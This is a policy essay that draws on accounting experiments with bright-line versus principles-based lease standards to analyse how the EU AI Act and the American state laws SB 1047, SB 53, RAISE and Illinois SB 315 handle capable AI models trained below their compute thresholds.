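Accounting researchers have run experiments, mostly about leases. A company that leases an aircraft for nearly all its working life has more or less bought it on credit. Under the older accounting standards, companies had to show such a "capital lease" on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt. Other leases, called operating leases, stayed off the balance sheet, which made the company look less indebted.

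American accounting standards classed a lease as a capital lease if it lasted at least 75% of the equipment's economic life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the equipment's value (Lim and Cheng, 2016, *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*). A company that wanted to hide the debt could negotiate a term of 74%. Companies seem to have changed their leases to avoid these bright lines. Earlier research cited in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, found that companies with many capital leases moved sharply towards operating leases after the American standard appeared. International standards used vaguer words, such as "the major part" of the asset's life.

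*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. Those given the vaguer standard were less likely to choose the flattering classification, and they agreed with one another more. In one comparison, 61% of 49 professionals who applied the 75% test to a borderline lease kept it off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of 47 who applied the "major part" wording.

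Hunter and colleagues' explanation is that somebody who stays within a numerical limit can point to the number, while somebody who relies on a phrase like "the major part" may have to defend that choice to an auditor or a regulator. The officers in Agoglia and colleagues' experiments did worry about having to do so. The strength of the company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees its accounts, made a difference only under the precise standard, perhaps because officers applying the vague one were already cautious enough.

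The effect can reverse, however. Hunter and colleagues gave a similar problem to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers. Half had the 75% test and half had "the major part". According to Hunter's presentation of the design, some participants also read that the company's executives could sell their shares at any time, and others that they had to hold them for five years. When executives could sell at once, the vague wording again produced less aggressive accounts, but when they had to wait five years, it produced more aggressive ones. Hunter and colleagues suggest that long-term incentives shift people's attention from regulators to the company's goals. So vague wording alone does not make people cautious, and they may also have to care what the reviewer of their work thinks.

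In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) studied how financial managers' choices depend on both the standard and the type of auditor they face. Principles-based standards may also make auditors stricter. Lim and Cheng describe an experiment in which 97 auditors were more likely to restrain an aggressive client under such a standard.

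Later court decisions may weaken the effect. Lim and Cheng also report a study in which mock juries considered the same aggressive accounting under a precise and an imprecise standard. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounts broke a precise standard, and most found for the auditor when the standard was imprecise. People may fear a vague standard more than necessary, and if they learn this from decided cases, they could become less cautious.

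### Did anyone test the combination?

These experiments mostly compare a number with a vague phrase. Neither Agoglia and colleagues nor Hunter and colleagues gave any participant both, so their results don't show whether a catch-all still restrains people who can also point to a bright line. This is a serious gap, because the reassurance of a number may cancel the caution that a vague phrase encourages.

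A lease accounting standard that came into force in Britain in 1984 combined a numerical threshold with judgment (Thomson 2003). Accountants were to presume that a lease was a finance lease (the British term for a capital lease) if the payments came to 90% or more of the asset's value. But the standard-setters did not mean the 90% figure as a strict definition. Accountants were supposed to consider all the terms of the lease, so one at 89% could still count as a finance lease and belong on the balance sheet.

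Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, come closest to testing such an arrangement. They followed retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US through a period when Australia and the UK moved to international accounting standards. Neither an explicit duty to apply a principle nor the removal of bright lines made companies report materially more capital leases.

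Henderson and O'Brien's finding conflicts with *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, Pasewark and Riley, 2012), which compared 32 large companies using American standards with 32 similar ones using international standards. In 2009 the median company in the American group reported 3% of its leases as capital leases, against 10% in the international group. Ten companies in the American group reported none, against four in the international group. This result fits the experiments, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Henderson and O'Brien studied changes in standards within countries, which makes their finding harder to dismiss. Accountants who have used a number for twenty years may keep using it after it is removed from the standard.

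Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand's experiment, *Judgments of auditors on "principles" versus "guidance" in lease accounting standard*, studied Japanese auditors working with the principle that a lease transfers "substantially all" of an asset's value and with numerical guidance of about 90%. The principle and the number moved the auditors' judgments in opposite directions. This suggests that accountants can treat the number as a substitute for the principle, even when the drafters meant it as an illustration. But the result may not apply to managers designing a lease, because auditors review leases that others have designed.

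Feldman and Smith, who doubted that vague wording deters the right people, tested a different combination with Boussalis. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017), they asked eight groups of people to edit a document. The groups differed in whether their instructions were detailed or general, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether people knew that their work would be reviewed. Detailed instructions with an appeal to good faith were close to a rule with a catch-all. The researchers expected this pairing to work well because the details would tell people what to do and the appeal would strengthen their commitment. They expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to secure compliance but damage trust and the quality of the work.

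Detailed instructions did improve performance compared with general ones. That supports keeping the specific part of a hybrid when people need guidance, but it doesn't show that the good-faith part helped. People editing a document also have little to gain from cheating. An AI developer deciding whether to accept burdensome duties is more like the financial officers who had an incentive to hide a lease.

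### Second-guessing an AI developer

The lease experiments give the best reason to think a vague clause can restrain someone who would like to evade it, probably because people worry that a credible outsider will challenge their decision. An auditor checks a company's accounts every year, and investors can sue over them. An AI developer would lack that worry if it could decide privately that its model falls outside a catch-all, since it may never have to justify the decision to anyone.

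Catch-all clauses also need penalties. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, build a model in which principles lead to more informative accounts but are harder to enforce, so the better choice depends on the size of the penalties. Consistent with this, British and Canadian legislators added penalties after years of experience without them.

Tax authorities also see many similar schemes. The second and third British panels could rely on the first one's reasoning about gold bullion, and advisers could read all three opinions. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each new model differs from the last, so a regulator may take years to build useful precedents. But a regulator with so few companies to supervise could examine each of them far more closely than HMRC can examine its taxpayers.

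Timing is a bigger obstacle. HMRC can recover unpaid tax years later, with interest, and end up roughly where it would have been. The first panel opinion under the British rule came four years after the rule began. Several generations of AI models would appear in that time, and a later decision cannot undo an attack that a model helped someone carry out. Export control is the better precedent here, because an exporter that receives a letter must stop before the next shipment. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, there is no further shipment to stop, so the precedent is less helpful.

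The European duty to notify could also suit AI. A developer is usually the first to learn that a model below the compute threshold performs like one above it, just as an exporter may be the first to learn what a customer intends. If the developer had to report that test result, an outsider could decide how to respond. Customs officers can inspect shipments, but an AI regulator would still need some way to find out about results that a developer didn't report.

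## How does the EU AI Act combine its compute threshold with judgment?

Like European export control, the EU's AI Act depends on companies to notify the authorities. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider" in the Act) must tell the Commission when the model meets the test for systemic risk. It is less clear whether this duty covers a highly capable model below the compute threshold. If it doesn't, a provider risks very little by not reporting such a model.

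The provider of a model with systemic-risk status must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Following the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance.

### A fixed number and a moving test

Article 51 starts with a standard that puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" (current text, AI Act Service Desk). The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and evaluators should assess them with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level is not fixed. A model that led the field in 2024 may no longer meet the test by 2026, even though its own capabilities have not declined.

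Providers can check whether a model meets the presumption at 10^25 operations. But that number is fixed, while the underlying test compares models with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the threshold, to train Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. As the best models move further above the threshold, more of the models over it will be ordinary ones, so it becomes more overinclusive. A general-purpose model below the threshold also becomes less likely to match the best models. The catch-all may then matter most for specialised models and for modest models that a great many people use.

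*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that leading capabilities are not enough on their own and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. This is roughly a risk that comes from those capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Commission starts from the capabilities and leaves it to the provider to argue and prove that there is no such risk. The two readings could still lead to the same result in many cases.

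### What counts towards 10^25

Providers estimate their own compute. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells them to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating private training data with another model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. A model can still become more capable without any increase in the compute its provider has to count.

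A provider may estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Suppose a provider uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that on average. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold of 10^25. The provider can instead estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of training text.

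The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but applying even the bright line takes some judgment when a model is close to it.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Splitting the work into stages therefore doesn't reset the compute count. A model that took 9.2 × 10^24 operations before release crosses the threshold if its provider uses another 10^24 to improve it, so providers below the threshold have to keep tracking their totals.

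### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission wants them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive months before anyone can test the model.

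A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk can send its arguments with the notification. Under the Commission's guidelines, the arguments must be substantial enough to put the presumption "manifestly" into question. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

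Providers cannot win this argument by pointing to their safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that somebody must keep assessing, and the safeguards are part of the provider's compliance. Otherwise a company could use its safeguards to exempt itself from the Act's safety requirements.

The provider must comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, so a delay takes more of the provider's time and money but doesn't leave the model unsupervised. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it notifies the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

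The rebuttal looks fairly safe for a clause that narrows the rule, because an outsider decides whether it applies, the applicant has to produce the evidence, and the obligations remain in force while the request is under review.

### What the Commission considers before it designates a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must take seven criteria into account, which the consultancy Springflod reproduces in Springflod's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*:

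1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the data set;
3. the compute used for training, or a combination of signs such as its cost, duration and energy use;
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
5. benchmark results and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
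6. whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
7. the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights or pass marks. The first three overlap heavily, since compute depends on the other two. The fifth is the most useful for judging a surprisingly capable model below the compute threshold.

The sixth criterion contains a second bright line. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one criterion, so the Commission must still make an overall judgment about whether a model that passes this number is a systemic-risk model. The number also works better for models sold through accounts, where the company can count its business customers, than for models that anyone can download, which may have few registered users even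 if many businesses rely on them.

The Commission appears able to designate a mediocre model solely because it is widely used, since Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the model's provider would have a respectable argument against designation. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

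### Sixty scientists and a gatekeeper

The scientific panel gives the Commission a source of information besides the providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The members can't work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one.

The European Commission's *Article 90* and *Recital 163* allow the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. A majority of all members, 31 of the 60, must agree. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, two weeks to deal with a complete alert. The office can open an investigation or close the matter.

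The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. At least a third of its members must support any request for a provider's documents, and the AI Office may refuse it. These rules protect companies from speculative demands, but scientists who are concerned about a model may struggle to learn enough about it to persuade 30 colleagues.

Article 52 says the Commission may designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk, but does not mention alerts that a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic-risk status. This drafting mismatch probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after reading either kind of alert.

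A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the last decision. A provider that only thinks the original designation was wrong has no new reasons to offer, so it would presumably have to go to court.

### A weak model above the line, and a modified one

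Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations but expects it to score far below the leading models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the compute threshold. It can attach forecasts and argue that the model won't be among the most advanced. That argument looks good now that some models use more than ten times as much compute. Still, the provider has to meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees, which may be expensive for a small company.

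Cedar, another invented model, is one firm's modification of another firm's systemic-risk model. The Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider, so the Commission's guidelines give a test. The firm becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original.

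If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a third of that is 2 × 10^25. A firm that uses 2.5 × 10^25 to modify it into Cedar becomes Cedar's provider, and the Commission presumes that Cedar has high-impact capabilities because the original had them. The firm must notify the Commission and take on the duties. A firm that uses only 1.5 × 10^25 probably doesn't become a provider, even though its modification alone took more compute than the threshold for a new model.

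The result changes if the firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute went into the original model. The Commission then uses a much lower limit, a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24), and the same modification makes the firm a provider.

The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could presumably act on a smaller modification that made a model far more dangerous. This would be easier to rely on if the Commission had stated it in the guidelines, as it did for the compute figure it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose. There, it explains that exceptional models can fall on either side. The Commission also accepts that few modifications may currently reach the one-third figure, which is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos recommended for counting fine-tuning under American rules.

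### Can a provider below the line just wait?

The hardest invented case is Birch, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations that matches the best models available. Its provider knows this from running the benchmarks.

The wording of the Act suggests that a provider must notify the European Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which concerns capabilities. The compute figure appears in a separate paragraph as one way of showing them. The Commission also considers, in its guidelines, that a model is in the systemic-risk class from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, and that its provider must comply from then on.

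Yet two footnotes in the same guidelines say the opposite about notification. Under them, until the Commission changes the threshold or adds benchmarks, the only triggers are crossing the compute line and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* offers some support for this, since the recital links notification to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", and Birch doesn't meet them. A practical argument against a broader duty is that, without official benchmarks, providers would have to guess whether their models match the most advanced ones, and honest companies could guess wrong.

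These positions have different consequences for Birch's provider:

| How the Commission treats Birch | Must the provider notify? | When do the duties start? | Can it be fined for the time before a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the wording of Article 52 | Yes | When Birch gains the capabilities | Yes, for failing to notify and for neglecting the duties |
| It follows its guidelines on classification and their footnotes | No | When Birch gains the capabilities | Perhaps, for neglecting the duties |
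| It designates Birch under Annex XIII | No | When the provider learns of the decision | No |

The last row is the most likely outcome. When the Commission designates a model, it can backdate the duties if the provider broke the duty to notify. However, according to the Commission's own footnotes, Birch's provider had no such duty. The Commission could still try to fine the provider for neglecting the other duties, but it would have to prove that Birch matched the most advanced models on a particular date, and no official measure of this exists.

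The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice might read Article 52 more strictly. But the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on them, so a provider accused of failing to notify the Commission could cite them in its defence. For now, it seems that a provider below the compute threshold can wait for the Commission to identify it.

Designation is therefore a weak deterrent. In the earlier calculation, a provider loses almost nothing extra by being caught, apart from any damage to its reputation. Under its procedure, the Commission also treats a company that planned around the threshold no more harshly than one that just built an efficient model. Once the Commission has designated Birch, however, its provider faces the same fines as any other provider for ignoring the duties.

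By contrast, a provider that trains a model above the threshold, say with 2 × 10^25 operations, and does not notify the Commission has plainly broken Article 52. The Commission can designate the model, treat the duties as having applied from the day the model crossed the threshold, and fine the provider.

### A real model at a tenth of the threshold

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, could significantly help people at some stages of creating a biological threat, and that this would justify designating it despite its modest compute.

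The Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines use a separate compute figure for this decision, 10^23 operations, which ESM3 easily exceeds. But the criteria also include generating language, or making images or video from text, and the guidelines exclude models that can only do a narrow range of tasks. A supporter of designation could reply that the guidelines make an exception for unusually versatile models, and that Annex XIII specifically mentions biological sequences.

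Another dispute would be over what to compare ESM3 with. It can't match a leading chatbot at most things, though it may be among the most advanced models for proteins. The annex refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests that the Commission can compare ESM3 with other protein models. If it can't, the catch-all would miss some narrow models that are dangerous because of what they specialise in.

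### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and the Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

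According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could help it find a model like Birch, since an employee may know about test results that the provider has no duty to report.

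As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designations or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. No scientific panel alert or successful rebuttal seems to be public either. We can infer little from this about how the clauses will work, because the panel is only six months old and the Commission could have accepted rebuttals without announcing them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so some of the best-known models above the compute threshold are still in a transitional period.

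A published list would make the system easier to check, because outside researchers could look for capable models that aren't on it and ask why. They can't easily do that now. The Commission may still keep trade secrets off the list.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do on its own initiative. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. The unit can give each of those models some attention, but it has much less time to search for unusual models below the threshold.

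### Should the line move?

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

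The legislature also kept the number unchanged. In 2026 it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament backed on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers updated in October 2026, explains that the new law addresses problems such as missing technical standards, and postpones some rules on high-risk AI systems. The text of Article 51 as it stood on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

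The best argument for a higher threshold is that 10^25 no longer singles out the most advanced models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a compute estimate, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Many of the estimates are rough, but a threshold of 10^26 would clearly have covered far fewer models in mid-2025. Epoch AI puts the two models on the list from the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, so the higher threshold would not have covered either.

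If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the number of models above it will keep growing. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the number only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

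However, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations doesn't become harmless because someone else trains a larger one. Because algorithms have improved, such a model can probably do more today than one trained with the same compute could when legislators chose the threshold. People who care about the absolute level of danger therefore have reason to keep the threshold low, even though the Act's definition is based on comparing models with one another.

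Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also shift the burden of identifying models and producing evidence from providers to the Commission for models just below the new line. At present, the provider of a model between 10^25 and 10^26 must identify itself, and must produce evidence if it wants an exemption. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have to find the dangerous models just below it and justify designating them, despite having less information than the providers. Under the Commission's current guidelines, those providers could wait until it acted.

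The rebuttal procedure can relieve weaker models while keeping the compute threshold low. It is less useful if decisions are slow, since a company that waits a year for release has already carried most of the burden. If 200 models were above the threshold and providers sought release for a quarter of them, the Commission would have to assess 50 cases, each with its own benchmarks and forecasts. A higher threshold looks more attractive if the AI Office can't handle that many.

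Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable without constant revision. But a provider would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret, so the threshold would lose some of the certainty that makes it useful.

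The Commission could also raise the compute threshold and add a benchmark. A provider whose model passed a set score would then have to notify the Commission whatever its compute, and Birch's provider could no longer rely on the footnotes. The Commission would also need to require providers near the compute threshold to run the test, because otherwise a company could avoid learning its score. It could draw on reports about compute thresholds and ways of categorising models, which its research centre, the JRC (2025), commissioned.

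## How have American AI laws dealt with capable models below the compute line?

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a capable model below the compute threshold. American lawmakers have drafted several clauses with a similar purpose and then removed them. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure.

### A broad definition without a duty

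Executive Order 14110 defined the models it was concerned with in two ways. One definition was open-ended and covered models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. As in the EU, adding safeguards did not take a model out of that definition.

The order told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim conditions until it did. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the interim conditions tested general-purpose models only by compute, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

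Suppose a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could clearly help a novice make a nerve agent. It could have fitted the broad definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report under the placeholder. The broad definition gave the department a guide for writing the permanent conditions, but in the meantime it didn't add any models to the reporting requirement.

The lower compute threshold for biological models was a second bright line that addressed one gap. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would presumably have been well over it. A second threshold can cover specialised models without relying on anyone's discretion, but only in fields the drafters have thought of.

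### From "or" to "and"

The May 2024 version of California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer to a working catch-all with a performance test, which would have covered models that matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for that performance fell by two-thirds every year, for example, a developer could reach it with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2027, and the bill would still have covered the model.

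The bill's critics feared that the performance test would eventually catch smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In June 2024 Wiener removed the test and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. He argued that the bill should apply to well-resourced developers without placing new burdens on startups.

Rowan is an invented model that a developer trains with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi cites a rough estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, training Rowan costs $84 million. The table also shows what happens if a better algorithm gives the developer the same performance from half the compute, or if the developer trains a larger version.

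| How the developer trains Rowan | Cost | May 2024 bill | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $84 million | Covered by the compute test | Not covered |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, same performance | $42 million | Covered by the performance test | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $140 million | Covered by the compute test | Covered |

The final bill covered only models that met both its compute test and its cost test, so Rowan escapes even when it is over the compute line. If Clark's lower estimate was right, the cost test mattered from the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says it would make no difference at first.

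Falling prices would also have raised the effective threshold. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, and at half that price it buys 2.9 × 10^26. thezvi complained that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger, but accepted that the change might not matter much in practice. The largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model, and the earlier bill already offered an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities.

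The cost test also meant that regulators could exempt models by changing the bill's compute threshold, but could hardly add any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that a new state agency could change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. The committee thought the compute threshold might have to come down if models trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous. But at Clark's price such a model would cost $7 million, so it would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold.

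SB 1047 was more open-ended about harms than about models. Its list of critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity". It also had an anti-avoidance clause, which required courts to look past a corporate structure that a developer had set up purposely and unreasonably to limit its liability. That clause might have helped against a developer that used a shell company, but it would not have extended the bill to a model whose training run was too cheap to be covered.

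Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the bill partly because it covered too few models, after Wiener had narrowed it to satisfy critics who thought it would cover too many. Keeping the performance test would have answered only part of Newsom's objection, because the test relied on benchmarks of general performance and could still have missed a small model that was good at virology and little else.

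### California tries again

Legislators narrowed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in a similar way before it became law in September 2025. To meet objections, they excluded models below the compute threshold, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

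AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish some basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

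Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
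- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Unlike SB 1047's list, this one has no catch-all category. It would normally not cover a model that helped someone rig an election, or a thousand separate incidents that each killed one person. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in "substantially similar form", and the developer is the first to judge whether that exclusion applies.

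The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department may recommend replacing compute with something else, an option that Bommasani and colleagues wanted an updating mechanism to allow. Only the legislature can make the change.

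A developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations can therefore stop just below the line without any risk under SB 53. In the earlier calculation, the probability that a regulator steps in would be zero until the legislature changed the law. In the EU, a developer has to give at least some weight to the possibility of designation.

SB 53's whistleblower section does cover models below the compute line, because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any general-purpose model. Suppose a company with a frontier model also trains a nearly as capable model using 2 × 10^25 operations. An employee responsible for assessing serious risks can report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. The Attorney General can pass the report to the legislature or the federal government, but can't apply the rest of the law to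 the smaller model. Employees of companies that have never trained a frontier model don't get this protection.

### New York and Illinois follow

Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act originally extended to distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The act also had a $100 million floor for compute costs, which narrowed its scope. In March 2026 legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

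Removing the cost floor closed the loophole that Rowan would have had in the final version of SB 1047. But distillation is one of the most efficient ways to get high capability from little compute, so distilled models are among those most likely to fall below 10^26 operations. California's rule counts the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, so it should cover a fine-tuned version of a frontier model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a new, smaller model trained on the frontier model's answers.

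Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended one. The senate-passed version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 10^26 and $500 million triggers and the same closed list of catastrophic risks. It requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029, including any recommended updates to the law. As in California, the recommendations go to the legislature.

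### Following your own framework

SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies have the heaviest duties, but it lets those companies decide much of what the duties require. Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it tests whether its models meet them. The law doesn't set these thresholds, but it requires the developer to follow its published framework.

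Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside review before releasing any model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge. If it releases such a model without the review, it breaks the law. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties can apply to, so the publicity might matter more than the fine.

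This gives legal force to capability thresholds without requiring legislators to write them. It also lets developers word their own obligations, and vague obligations are harder to enforce than precise ones. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The framework has to cover only frontier models, so a company can leave out its smaller models.

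Someone also has to check whether a developer has followed its framework. California legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The Illinois senate's version requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they meet the framework requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents.

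### Should the law look at the company instead?

Some people have proposed dropping compute as the trigger because a model can be dangerous without being large. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build the most advanced models. Its sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

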